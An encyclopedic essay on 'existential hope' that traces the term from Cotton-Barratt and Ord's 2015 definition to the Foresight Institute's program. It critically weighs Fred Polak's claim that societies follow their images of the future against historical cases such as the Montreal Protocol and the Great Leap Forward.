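# Existential hope: efforts to describe good futures with advanced AI

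## What existential hope means

Existential hope is the chance of an event that would make humanity's long-term future far better than now expected. Its counterpart is existential risk, the chance of an event, such as human extinction, that would destroy most of the future's potential value. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute coined the term in a 2015 technical report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*.

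The phrase later took on a second, looser meaning. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that has supported work in nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI since 1986, uses it for the belief that people can build a flourishing future, and runs a project of that name to encourage people to describe such futures. Other nonprofits, writers, film producers and AI companies have published their own pictures of a good future. Many of these show life with advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, or more. These efforts rest on the claim, which has roots in the work of the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak, that a society cannot move towards a good future it cannot picture. Critics answer that a pleasant picture can make people complacent about the dangers, or can give companies an argument against limits on AI.

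### Three definitions of catastrophe

*Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), lists nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI as the main dangers. The case for working on them is that when the whole future is at stake, an action that cuts the chance of disaster by even a tiny amount could plausibly matter more than almost anything else a person might do. Estimates of that chance vary widely. The philosopher Torres reports that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human ones) within a hundred years at about one in ten, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, puts the probability of annihilation above 95 percent.

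Such numbers mean little until people agree on what event they are estimating. The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord like the clarity of this definition, and advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction. They then test the definition on a story in which a totalitarian regime takes over the earth and watches everyone so closely that no rebellion can start. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano fills the air with ash, farming becomes impossible for decades and everybody dies. Under this definition the catastrophe is the eruption, but the takeover had ruined the future long before, so anyone who wanted to protect that future should have feared the takeover.

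Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk and directed the Oxford institute, used a broader definition. It covers any risk that could prematurely wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically destroy its potential to develop in desirable ways. This definition correctly includes the takeover in this story, which destroyed that potential.

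Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the example so that the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If this doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes exactly the kind of event that people should strive to avoid. If it does count, the label seems odd if humanity later escapes, because the loss was never permanent. They argue that the mistake is to treat potential as something a civilization either has or lacks, when it comes in degrees.

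They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose, to put figures on their story, that a free future is worth 100, that life under the regime is worth nothing, and that freedom seemed assured before the takeover. The expected value is then 100. The takeover leaves a 5 percent chance of escape, so the expected value falls to 5. If the regime later closes the last way out, the expected value falls to zero. The story then contains two existential catastrophes, since each event removed most or all of the remaining expected value.

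Much now depends on the words "expected value", as the two admit. "Value" means whatever people care about and want in the world. "Expected" requires probabilities, and they use objective ones, meaning the real chances rather than anyone's beliefs about them. The reason came up in the discussion under *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, the paper's announcement on the forum LessWrong. Suppose astronomers discover a comet on course to hit the earth. Everyone's estimate of the future's value would drop sharply that day. If expected value depended on beliefs, the discovery itself would be the catastrophe, and it would be best never to look for comets. One of the two replied that they had specified objective probabilities to avoid this result, and had left value "deliberately subjective".

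Objective probabilities are hard to pin down, however, and Greaves prefers another fix. In her test case, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, and only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out, hope collapses, but the disaster has already happened. She uses the probabilities that the available evidence supports, and counts only how much an event would *cause* the prospects to worsen, not what it reveals about them. The public's discovery doesn't count, because it only reveals that the regime is permanent. She also defines the "large fraction" as a fraction of the difference between the future as it stands and one in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly.

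Another difficulty is mathematical. Anders Sandberg (2015), a colleague at the institute, pointed out in a blog post, *Existential risk and hope*, that if the future could hold unlimited value, its average value may be infinite or may not exist, and then no one can say what a large fraction of it would be. He suggests comparing the whole spread of outcomes before and after an event. If the event lowers the chance of reaching any given level of value, it made things worse, even if there is no average to compare.

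### The eucatastrophe

If the people in the story escape after all, the expected value rises from 5 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe: an event that causes there to be much more expected value after it than before. They took the word from J. R. R. Tolkien's essay "On Fairy-Stories" (they cite a 1947 edition). Tolkien joined the Greek *eu-*, "good", to "catastrophe" in its classical sense of a sudden turn, to name the unexpected change for the better that often ends a fairy tale.

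The world has probably seen such an event already. The origin of life may have vastly increased the expected value of the planet's future, and so may the origins of multicellular life and intelligence, to the extent that neither was inevitable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count any passage through a "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for an improbable step on the way to an advanced civilization, because the expected value is low while success is unlikely and high once the step has been taken. Greaves adds the industrial revolution to the past candidates, and suggests the settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI as future ones.

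Existential hope is then the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. On this definition, existential hope does not depend on anyone feeling hopeful, so Earth had it even before life arose.

### What the concept adds to reducing risk

A small example shows where the new concept is useful and where it is not. In it, a future in which humanity survives is worth 100, extinction is worth nothing, and the chance of survival is 50 percent, so the expected value is 50. One discovery, a *safeguard* such as a reliable defence against engineered plagues, raises the chance of survival to 90 percent. Another, a *windfall*, leaves the danger unchanged but doubles the value of surviving.

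| Situation | Chance of survival | Worth of surviving | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either discovery | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Safeguard only | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| Windfall only | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| Both | 90% | 200 | 180 |

Both discoveries raise expected value greatly, so both look like eucatastrophes on the 2015 wording, but how firmly they qualify depends on the threshold. Greaves asks for an increase "comparable to or greater than" the existing expected value. The windfall adds 50 to an existing 50 and meets this threshold; the safeguard adds 40 and roughly meets it. She also mentions, crediting Ord, that one could require an increase of many times the existing value, in which case neither would qualify. A "discovery" must also change the chances, as a vaccine does. If scientists merely learned that the danger had been small all along, people would feel the same relief, but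 the objective chances would not have changed.

The safeguard reduces existential risk, and everyone could have praised it for that before 2015, so the vocabulary of hope adds nothing. The windfall doubles the expected value of the future but leaves the chance of extinction at 50 percent, so a person who tracked only that chance would see no change. Reducing risk can also never add more than 50 in the example, because the chance of survival can't exceed 100 percent. Once that chance is 90 percent, removing all the remaining danger adds only 10, whereas doubling the worth of surviving adds 90. If the chance is only 10 percent, doubling the worth adds 10, and raising the chance to 50 percent adds 40. The concept of hope therefore matters most to people who think survival is fairly likely.

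The windfall can still be described in terms of existential catastrophe. If a future worth 200 was possible all along, a civilization that settles for 100 has wasted half its potential, and on Bostrom's definition that waste may itself be a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede this, but defend the new word on the grounds that events come to mind more easily than non-events. When life fails to arise on a planet where it might have, "a eucatastrophe that never came" is a clearer description than "a catastrophe lasting billions of years". This is a modest claim for a new word, and probably an appropriate one.

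One commenter on LessWrong doubted that windfalls exist, suggesting that any civilization that avoids extinction may end up spreading through space in much the same way. The surviving futures would then all be worth about the same, and nobody could add much extra value. The commenter also thought the idea could be dangerous when applied to AI, because people should cooperate to make its arrival safe, and a race in which each group pursues its own private eucatastrophe would get in the way. A respondent for the paper agreed that most of the leverage comes from affecting whether there is a long future at all. But they argued that fixating on risks draws attention to strategies that attack the risks directly, when it may be better to aim for "a positive intermediate state", a condition of the world from which later dangers are easier to handle.

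In *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt proposed finding something that would greatly increase the expected value of the future and then trying to achieve it. His two examples were governments that plan further ahead and a change in values that makes it normal to care about avoiding suffering. He noted that the benefit of each might come from making something bad less likely. He also compared the idea with a "trajectory change", the philosopher Nick Beckstead's term for a lasting shift in the path of history. It is hard to tell when a trajectory has changed, because nobody knows the far future, but people can have a much better idea of how their expectations have changed.

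Greaves explains why the two projects so often coincide. Suppose a future with some outcome S is worth far more than a future without it, which is still worth far more than extinction. If the values are, for illustration, 100, 10 and 0, the result depends on how likely S already is.

| Chance of S | Expected value now | Change if S happens | Change if S fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 | +89.1 | −0.9 |
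| 50% | 55 | +45 | −45 |
| 99% | 99.1 | +0.9 | −89.1 |

When a good outcome S is as likely as not, its arrival is a eucatastrophe and its failure a catastrophe, so making S more likely both raises existential hope and lowers existential risk. If S is nearly certain, only its failure would be a major change, and if S is very unlikely, only its arrival would be. For advanced AI, this means that someone who expects disaster will see a good outcome as a eucatastrophe, while someone who expects things to go well will see the same outcome as normal and worry about losing it.

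Her other exception concerns what people would call an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is clearly an event, but it would be strange to call humanity's never founding one a catastrophe, because that is not an event. A particular event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe.

In their 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt and Ord divided existing work into two strategies: some people avert specific threats and so reduce existential risk, while others make the world "robustly well-prepared" for whatever comes and so increase existential hope. Greaves finds this link between preparation and hope obscure. If what comes is more danger, preparing for it is an indirect way to reduce risk. The same difficulty arises in the LessWrong announcement, which assigned organisations to the two strategies. It listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,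 which works on AI safety, under risk, but added in brackets that if the institute was aiming to build a safe AI, it was also seeking to increase hope.

Greaves writes that bringing about a eucatastrophe may be extraordinarily valuable, just as preventing a catastrophe can be. Whether it is in practice depends on whether any eucatastrophes are plausible, how much people can do to make them more likely, and what resources that would take. She leaves these questions open.

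### From a chance to a belief

Almost at once, a reader commenting on Cotton-Barratt's forum post objected that "existential hope" sounds like the opposite of existential despair. He thought it would add to the confusion caused by "existential risk", which already sounds like a term from existentialism, and preferred "astronomical risks" and "astronomical benefits". Cotton-Barratt replied that he had not noticed the problem but did not think it was reason enough to drop the term. He said English has no word for the chance of something good. Early drafts of the paper had used only "existential eucatastrophe", which had the right meaning, but someone pointed out that most readers would see "catastrophe" in it and assume something bad. He quite liked another suggestion, "existential dream", but thought a dream does not sound like something one can increase or decrease.

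The word "existential" was no clearer than "hope." *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls it strange that its writers have not seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means in an interview or essay.

In ordinary use, hope is a state of mind. Milona and Stockdale (2018), in *Hope*, an introduction to the philosophy of the subject, give its typical starting point as a desire for an outcome combined with a belief about it. In August 2018, Moore (2018) introduced readers of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking to a new website, ExistentialHope.com. Its founder, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, had named it after the 2015 paper, but in the passage Moore quotes she is talking about attitudes, with hope as the opposite of despair. She wants people to give up "fatalism in the face of doomsday" for an "intelligent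 optimism" that sublime futures are within reach, and she wants tools that lead to action.

By December the looser sense had spread. The host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018) announced "a message of existential hope". Sandberg, one of her guests, tried to connect the two meanings that same month in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*. He borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Jayne Waterworth between hoping for things that have some real probability and hoping for things that are merely possible. Fixing climate change is an example of the first, since people have some idea how it might happen, and resurrecting the dead is an example of the second. Sandberg argued that hope for existential eucatastrophes can be of the first kind, because people have improved the conditions of their own lives before. He also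 distinguished hope from optimism, the general view that good things are likely, since a hopeful person can see overwhelming problems and still hope that something will get us through.

The Foresight Institute's newsletter, Existential Hope, currently defines the term as a state of mind, "the belief that we can build a future" in which humanity flourishes as well as survives. The newsletter adds that great outcomes are possible if people act, but not guaranteed. In other Foresight material, the belief also involves a commitment. According to the notes to its podcast episode *Allison Duettmann on Existential Hope*, the purpose of collecting good scenarios is to have "more people commit to creating a brighter future". The institute's *Re-launching Existentialhope.com* contrasts existential hope with acting out of "existential angst", which is close to the reading that the forum commenter had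 feared. The publisher of Beard's *Existential Hope* (2025), a book by a researcher on existential risk, likewise presents it as an answer to an "epidemic of existential anxiety" as well as to threats to human survival.

In the 2015 sense, existential hope is a chance, which is a fact about the world, so a person can be wrong about how much of it there is. In the later sense it is a belief, which can grow while the chance stays the same or shrinks. For example, a film might convince a million people that the future will be splendid while the chance of survival stays at 50 percent. The belief raises the chance only if it leads people to act in ways that help.

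### Five questions for every picture

The efforts to describe good futures differ in scale, money and purpose, and five questions make them comparable.

1. *Who does the picturing?* The 2015 definition leaves "value" to whatever people care about, and people care about different things. When a reader of Cotton-Barratt's post hoped for a breakthrough that would let everyone work less or not at all, another doubted that taking work away would improve society and asked how anyone would share out the surplus fairly.
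2. *Who pays?* A company that earns money from AI has a reason to prefer pictures in which more AI, sooner, turns out well.
3. *Are the dangers in the picture?* A future worth 100 with a 50 percent chance of arriving has an expected value of 50. An artist who paints only the 100 has left out half of the calculation, and it is the half that people may be able to change.
4. *Does it name something a person can do?* Sandberg cites the work of the psychologist Snyder, for whom a hopeful disposition consists of a sense that one can reach one's goals and an ability to find routes to them. A picture without a route supplies, at most, the goal.
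5. *Has anyone measured an effect?* Makers of hopeful pictures usually say that they want to move people to act. Downloads, prizes and praise do not show that anyone did, and only a comparison with people who never saw the picture can separate its influence from the enthusiasm its audience already had.

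## Fred Polak's claim that societies follow their images of the future

The belief that hopeful images of the future move people to act is much older than any attempt to measure their effect. Its best-known defence is *The Image of the Future*, a work of history in which the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak argued that a society thrives while its image of the future is positive and declines once that image fades.

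Polak (1907–1985) was a scholar, company director, government adviser and politician, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Polak, Fred*, and his 1946 doctoral thesis already dealt largely with the study of the future. He was Jewish and spent years of the German occupation in hiding. His translator, the sociologist and peace campaigner Elise Boulding, wrote in *Futurology and the Imaging Capacity of the West* (1970) that when he sat down to write the book in The Hague in 1951, he felt an extreme urgency to warn his colleagues that the West was losing its ability to envision. The two Dutch volumes came out in 1955 as *De toekomst is verleden tijd*, "The Future Is Past Time", a pun on *verleden tijd*, which also means "past tense". Boulding's English translation followed in 1961 and an abridged version in 1973.

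### What counts as an image

Polak observes that people live in two worlds at once, the present they experience and a future they imagine. The future they imagine changes how they see the present, and therefore how they act. He uses "image of the future" to mean an imagined future that a whole society shares. He thinks private images work in the same way, but leaves them out because his subject is large social and cultural change. A shared image expresses the society's values, and each retelling strengthens them. He holds that its force is partly intellectual but comes largely from feeling, beauty and faith. A forecast of next year's harvest would not count as an image of the future, even if the whole society accepted it.

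Polak believed that only an elite receives a society's images of the future, in dreams, visions and similar encounters with "the Other", according to *Pull of the Future*, a chapter of a master's thesis on how people imagine the future. Legend, myth and art then translate the images for everyone else. Boulding came close to endorsing this view in a note to her essay. She cited research in which creative writers far outscored engineers, military officers and independent inventors on a test of verbal and abstract thinking, and she found it attractive to imagine handing government policy to the best science fiction writers. Writers would be expected to do well on such a test, and their scores are not evidence of whose futures would be good to live in.

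Polak distinguishes images by who brings the good future about. In an eschatological image (from the theology of the end of the world), God brings paradise, believers wait for it, and human attempts to build it are futile at best and heretical at worst. A utopian image shows a radically better world that people could make for themselves. Polak opens with two religious images that he thinks are still influential: the Old Testament prophets' promise that Israel would rise again, and the kingdom of heaven that Jesus preached. He argues that images of the future turned overwhelmingly towards this world with the Enlightenment.

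Polak also sorts eras by their outlook. In *Why Imagine The Future?*, Boulding summarises his scheme as alternating waves of optimism and pessimism about reality, combined with a belief that people are either partners of God or Nature or helpless. This gives four possible combinations, though she describes only the two extremes.

| | People can change the course of things | People are helpless |
|---|---|---|
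| **The world is basically good** | Utopian confidence, which Polak credits with powerful social change | Patient trust in a paradise to come |
| **The world is basically bad** | Reform or revolt against the odds | Paralysis, which Polak saw in Europe after 1945 |

### How an image acts on events

Polak reverses the common assumption that the past and the present produce the future. Ruud van der Helm, a futures scholar quoted in *Pull of the Future*, compares Polak's idea to a magnet that draws the past and present towards it. The comparison is not literal, since a future that does not exist yet cannot pull anything, but people's images of the future exist now and can affect events in the ordinary way. According to Boulding, these images shape people's intentions, which guide the daily choices of individuals, families, firms and nations, and together those choices move them towards the future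 they imagine.

When an image of the future succeeds, it changes society. That change alters the values that gave the image its strength, so people need a new one. Polak calls this "self-elimination" and considers it healthy as long as new images keep appearing. The process can be slow. He compares some images to time bombs that go off long afterwards, at a time and in a way their makers cannot control.

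Polak claimed that in his own day, for the first time in the three thousand years of Western civilization, people had largely lost the capacity, and perhaps even the will, to renew their images of the future. He saw a vacuum where those images had been, and a dislike of any picture of the future, religious or worldly. He thought existentialist philosophy and dystopian fiction deepened this vacuum, and that the failure of Marxism had done lasting damage to utopian thought. He called the retreat into present concerns "defuturizing", but he believed that awareness of the future was only dormant, and he wrote his book to revive it.

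### The utopians and the working day

According to the SF Encyclopedia, Polak tries to show that positive images preceded and accompanied every great transformation from classical Greece through the Renaissance, the Reformation and the Enlightenment to the rise of parliamentary democracy. The period from the Enlightenment to the nineteenth century is the easiest to check, because its images appear mostly in dated books. Boulding's essay on Polak cites writers including Defoe, Swift, Fénelon and Rousseau, and then the early socialists Robert Owen, Henri de Saint-Simon and Charles Fourier. Polak's evidence is that many institutions that now seem ordinary, including universal suffrage, social security, trade unions, education for all and the shorter working week, first appeared as fancies in utopian writing.

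Working hours make a good test of Polak's claim, because images of a better society came before the laws that limited them. Thomas More's *Utopia* described a six-hour working day in 1516, when nobody could have legislated for one. Three centuries later Robert Owen, who ran cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, published plans for a rational and cooperative society and pressed Parliament to limit the hours of factory children. An 1819 act barred children under nine from cotton mills and limited those under sixteen to twelve hours a day, and an 1847 act introduced a ten-hour day for women and young people in textile factories.

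The details fit the theory less well. Owen had been improving conditions at New Lanark since 1800, well before he published his vision, so it partly described what he had already done. The 1819 act was far weaker than his own proposal and almost impossible to enforce. The leading campaigners for the later, stronger laws were evangelical Tories such as Lord Ashley, who rejected Owen's new society and relied heavily on testimony to Parliament about exhausted and injured children. Owen did try to build the society he had envisioned, at New Harmony in Indiana in 1825, but the community broke up within about two years.

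Utopian books also contain many ideas that never came true. More's Utopians keep slaves and chain them with gold, and Fourier expected the sea to turn into something like lemonade. A list of the ideas that did come true is little evidence for Polak's claim without a count of those that did not.

### Cause, effect and the choice of cases

Polak concluded that the rise and fall of images "precedes or accompanies" the rise and fall of cultures. "Accompanies" makes this a much weaker claim, because if images and cultures simply rise together, the thriving society may be producing the hopeful images, or something else may be producing both. Fifteenth-century Florence, for example, had rich bankers who could pay artists and scholars, and people who are growing richer have reason to expect good things. Even if the image always came first, that would not show that it caused the culture to rise. A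 barometer falls before a storm without causing it, and writers may sense that life is improving before the signs historians usually look for appear.

To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to measure images and success at different dates. Polak did not attempt this, but in the 1950s the psychologist David McClelland did something similar for ambition rather than visions of the future. His team scored stories from 1920s schoolbooks in about twenty countries for themes of achievement. Countries with high scores tended to grow faster over the next 25 years, while stories from around 1950 had almost no relation to the growth that came before them. Polak's theory requires the same order, with images coming before success. But researchers who later compared the 1950 scores with growth over the following two decades found no link.

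Polak's choice of cases is a further weakness. He looked at periods that everybody already considered great and found hopeful images in them. To learn whether the images made a difference, he also needed to study societies whose equally vivid hopes failed or led to disaster. In 1856 a Xhosa girl in southern Africa, Nongqawuse, reported a prophecy that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, the dead would rise, new herds would appear and a storm would sweep the British into the sea. Believers killed about 400,000 animals, and tens of thousands of people starved. The prophecy fits Polak's description of a shared, religious image that comes from a visionary and moves a people to act together, but it led to famine instead of flourishing.

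A utopian image can do the same. In 1958 the Chinese government launched the Great Leap Forward, promising abundance and steel production that would overtake Britain's within fifteen years. Local officials, under pressure to show that the promises were being met, greatly exaggerated their harvests. The state took grain based on those reports, while many peasants were away from the fields making steel in backyard furnaces. Tens of millions of people died in the famine. The image did steer the country, and it did part of its damage because people who could see the failure did not dare to report it. A defender of Polak could reply that political terror was to blame and that a hopeful image is much safer where people are free to criticise it. That is probably true, but it means that a society's flourishing depends on criticism at least as much as on the image.

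Polak's book comes closest to a prediction in its diagnosis of his own time. He wrote that a culture does not survive for long once its image of the future has lost its vitality, and he believed that the West had lost even the ability to make new images. Over the next two decades, Western Europe had the fastest economic growth in its history, built welfare states and began to join its economies by treaty. Perhaps his diagnosis was wrong because he overlooked hopeful images. The Schuman Declaration of 1950, which proposed to make war between France and Germany materially impossible by pooling their coal and steel, is a likely example. If his diagnosis was right, the West prospered without such images, and his theory was wrong unless the decline is still to come, for which Polak gave no date.

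Boulding repeated the diagnosis at 75, forty years after the book came out, but she had doubts about parts of the theory. In the notes to her 1970 essay, she called Polak's account of the relationship between humans and the supernatural "exceedingly fuzzy". She also warned against making too much of the idea that contact with foreign peoples helps a culture imagine something wholly new, because if it did so reliably, she said, the West would not be accused of doing the world so much harm.

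Later assessments have been harsher. According to *Pull of the Future*, Polak reached his view through the philosophy of history rather than empirical study, and he tended to look for evidence that supported it instead of weighing both sides. The chapter quotes Dennis Morgan, who argued in 2015 that the image of the future as a force pulling society forward is a modern idea, tied to the belief in progress. If so, Polak was reading a modern idea back into ancient Israel and the Middle Ages. In 2005, Van der Helm described the book as a manifesto for an active cultural politics, which seems the fairest description. Its advice may still be good, but its claim about images of the future is not an empirical finding.

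It was still an influential manifesto. *Midwives of the future*, a history of the postwar futurist movement, groups Polak with the Bouldings, the journalist Robert Jungk, the peace researcher Johan Galtung and others as the people who made the future a utopian category again. People, including some of his own readers, were already beginning to supply the images of the future that Polak had found missing in the 1950s.

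### Three readings of the steering claim

People who commission pictures of a good future with AI need only part of Polak's theory of history, the claim that a society cannot move towards a good future it cannot picture. This may be called the steering claim. It can mean several things, and evidence against one meaning may not count against another.

Taken literally, Polak's claim is that a society must picture a better future in order to reach it, so one clear case of a society reaching a far better state that nobody had pictured would refute it. The industrial revolution, which Greaves counts among the likely eucatastrophes of the past, comes close. Adam Smith and David Ricardo, who lived through its early decades, expected growth to end in a stationary state, and neither foresaw anything like modern incomes. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, published in the 1620s, did picture a great research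 institute working for human benefit, and it inspired the founders of the Royal Society, but the mill owners who installed steam engines wanted lower costs.

A defender of Polak can make the weaker claim that no society *deliberately* reaches a future it cannot picture. This is much easier to defend but nearly empty, because doing something deliberately already involves having some idea of it. The question is then how detailed that idea has to be. Public health services have achieved a great deal with the goal that fewer children should die, which doesn't include a picture of a whole society.

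On a weaker reading, groups with a picture of the future they want are more likely to reach it than similar groups without one. Because this is a claim about likelihood, one counterexample cannot refute it. Evidence against it would come from a fair comparison in which people who had seen a hopeful picture did no more than people who had not, or did less because they felt that success was already on its way. Psychologists have run such comparisons on individuals, in laboratories and surveys, but nobody can randomly assign hopeful pictures of the future to whole societies. Polak's history cannot fill the gap, because he included no societies for comparison.

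On the most modest reading of Polak's claim, a shared picture of the future coordinates people who already agree on what they want. Suppose a hundred engineers want to build a new kind of railway. Track and trains are useless without each other, so each engineer may wait for the others. A shared picture lets each one guess what the rest are working on. It only has to make them confident that others will do their part, and need not change what they want. The novelist Neal Stephenson has made a similar case for the effect of science fiction on engineers.

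The case for the coordinating effect would be weaker if people who agree worked together just as well from a budget and a list of tasks, or if a detailed picture divided them by revealing differences that the vague goal had hidden. Something like this division happened to Owen. Many respectable people supported him when he focused on the treatment of factory children, but he lost much of that support in 1817, when he publicly denounced all existing religions as full of error while promoting his complete plan for a new society.

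### Steering away from a feared future

Ten years before Polak's book appeared, the philosopher Karl Popper argued against this approach in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He urged reformers to fight the worst evils of the present instead of working towards an ideal society. He argued that people agree more readily about suffering than about ideals, and that utopians who disagree tend to end up using force because no argument can settle which ideal is best. Small reforms are also easier to undo if they go wrong. If Popper is right, a society can improve enormously while its members picture only what they want to be rid of, and the campaign over factory children is evidence for this.

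Campaigners have often tried to move governments with pictures of future disasters. The most famous attempt is *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983. President Ronald Reagan had seen it privately in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, and admirers of the film have argued that it contributed to the treaty.

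The record supports a much weaker connection between the film and the treaty. Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in November 1981, two years before the broadcast, and in April 1982 he had said publicly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In his diary entry, he also resolved to do everything possible to have a deterrent as well as to prevent a war. The first American Pershing II missiles reached West Germany three days after the broadcast, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks. Polls from before and after the film found little change in what Americans thought about nuclear policy. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a military briefing that autumn on plans for nuclear war had reminded him of the film, which may therefore have strengthened a fear he already had. Other events of the same months pushed in the same direction, including the Soviet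 destruction of a Korean airliner in September and a NATO exercise in November that alarmed Moscow. Nobody can separate the film's effect from theirs, and the treaty also depended on Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

The treaty to protect the ozone layer is a better case for steering by fear. But contrary to the usual story, images of a hole in the layer over Antarctica did not frighten people into banning the chemicals responsible, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). British scientists reported the Antarctic loss in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The cause of the hole was still in dispute during the negotiations, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had set the hole aside for that reason. The measurements that tied it firmly to CFCs became public about two weeks after the signing.

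The negotiators acted instead on an older, less dramatic fear. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had calculated that CFCs would thin the ozone layer worldwide, and later studies estimated how many skin cancers this would cause. The United States had banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978 on this basis. Cutting CFCs also looked feasible, because DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Proof that CFCs were causing the ozone hole then helped governments agree to a complete phase-out in London in 1990. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

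So a feared future did help to move governments, and nobody needed a vision of a new society. This is strong evidence against the necessity reading in its literal form. It is weaker evidence against the belief that hopeful pictures help, because the treaty aimed to keep something everybody already had, an intact ozone layer, and people could want that without any effort of imagination. In the terms of the earlier example, the protocol was a *safeguard*, and fear is a good motive for safeguards. Fear gives people no reason to look for a *windfall*, so the argument for hopeful pictures is strongest where the good is new.

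Frightening images of the future can also lead to bad policy, because governments can act on them, as on hopeful ones, without checking whether they are true. In the 1960s and 1970s, alarming forecasts of overpopulation helped persuade governments and donors to support drastic birth control programmes. In 1976, during India's state of emergency, officials sterilised about six million men within a year, many of them under coercion. Most of the predicted famines did not happen.

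### Imagining a world without weapons

Boulding thought the peace movement of her time was full of fear but had very little idea of what it wanted. She recalled asking arms control specialists how a fully disarmed world would work, and they could not tell her. In the early 1980s, as campaigners on both sides of the Atlantic were warning of nuclear war, she and Warren Ziegler, who ran workshops on inventing the future, developed a series called "Imaging a World Without Weapons". They wanted to turn Polak's theory into a method that ordinary people could use in a weekend.

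Participants first list what they hope the world will have achieved in thirty years. They then do an exercise with childhood memories to loosen their imagination. Next, each of them imagines visiting the world of that year, which has no weapons, and observes how people settle quarrels, raise children and earn a living. Small groups compare what they have seen and work out what institutions such a world would need. Still imagining themselves in the future, the participants "remember" how it came about, moving back a few years at a time until they reach the present. Planners call this backcasting, which means starting from a desired future and working back to the steps that would have to come first. Finally, each person chooses something to do now.

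Boulding's method improves on Polak's in two ways. Polak left the making of images to a gifted minority, whereas Boulding opened it to anyone who signed up. Polak also never explained how a society gets from its image to the changes it wants, while the backward history requires participants to propose a route, though not necessarily a good one. Because the exercise begins after disarmament has succeeded, the hardest problems, such as what to do about a government that hides a few warheads, come up only if a participant thinks of them while working backward. Boulding knew that imagining could turn into escapism, and she thought people should guard against this by grounding it in history, spiritual awareness and knowledge of human folly.

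She was confident in the method because the same images kept coming back. Participants in the late twentieth century, like the utopians of the ancient past, pictured a clean, green world where men and women joyfully shared the abundance. This agreement is weak support for the method because it may come from a common human wish, but also from a common stock of stories or from the kind of person who would spend a weekend on disarmament. A wish that nearly everyone has always held also cannot explain why some societies have moved towards peace and others away from it. Nor does the image of a green and peaceful world show whether to reach it by treaty, unilateral disarmament or world government, which people who want peace disagree about.

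People who come to such a workshop already want a world without weapons, so the workshops could show at most that a picture of the future helps like-minded people coordinate. A test would have compared participants' actions in the following years with those of equally committed campaigners who had never attended. Boulding's essay contains no such comparison and no account of what the participants did afterward.

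## The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program

The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program has tried to share visions of a good future with many more people than attended Boulding's in-person weekend workshops, which depended on participants who already wanted disarmament. It has used a podcast, a newsletter, prizes, an animated film and a free online course that takes about ninety minutes. Much of its material concerns advanced AI, but it also covers ageing, disease and space travel.

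### From a list of links to a program

In 2018 Allison Duettmann, now the institute's chief executive, searched online for material about good futures with AI and found almost nothing, according to *A day in your life in 2035?*, the Existential Hope newsletter post that introduced the program's film. She began collecting what there was on ExistentialHope.com. *"Existential Hope" is the website the world needs*, her essay for the news site Quartz, explains the method. The collection was a series of Google Docs that recommended things to read, listen to and do, and she invited readers to suggest additions in comments. When Moore described the site that August, it had 24 topic pages, including one that covered nuclear war, runaway AI and other threats and listed organisations working against them.

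Hardly anything in the sample that Duettmann gave Quartz describes what life in a good future would be like. Nearly all of it is about thinking, feeling or cooperating better. It includes Yudkowsky's book on rationality, a manual for taking psychedelics, lectures on general semantics, and the advice to pick any book on communication and have the whole household read it. The full collection also had long-range predictions by Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, but the sample fits Duettmann's complaint that there was little to collect.

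The site was later inactive until the institute redesigned and relaunched it. By 2023 it was part of a program under Beatrice Erkers, who is now its director. Her background, according to Foresight Institute's *Beatrice Erkers*, is in publishing, comparative literature and the history of science and ideas. That background suits the program, which now commissions and publishes its own work as well as gathering other people's, as Duettmann had done.

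### The argument, link by link

Across its announcements and episode notes, the program argues that hopeful pictures of the future are scarce. It expects that if the institute makes more of them and circulates them widely, more people will encounter them, and some will choose work that brings a good future nearer.

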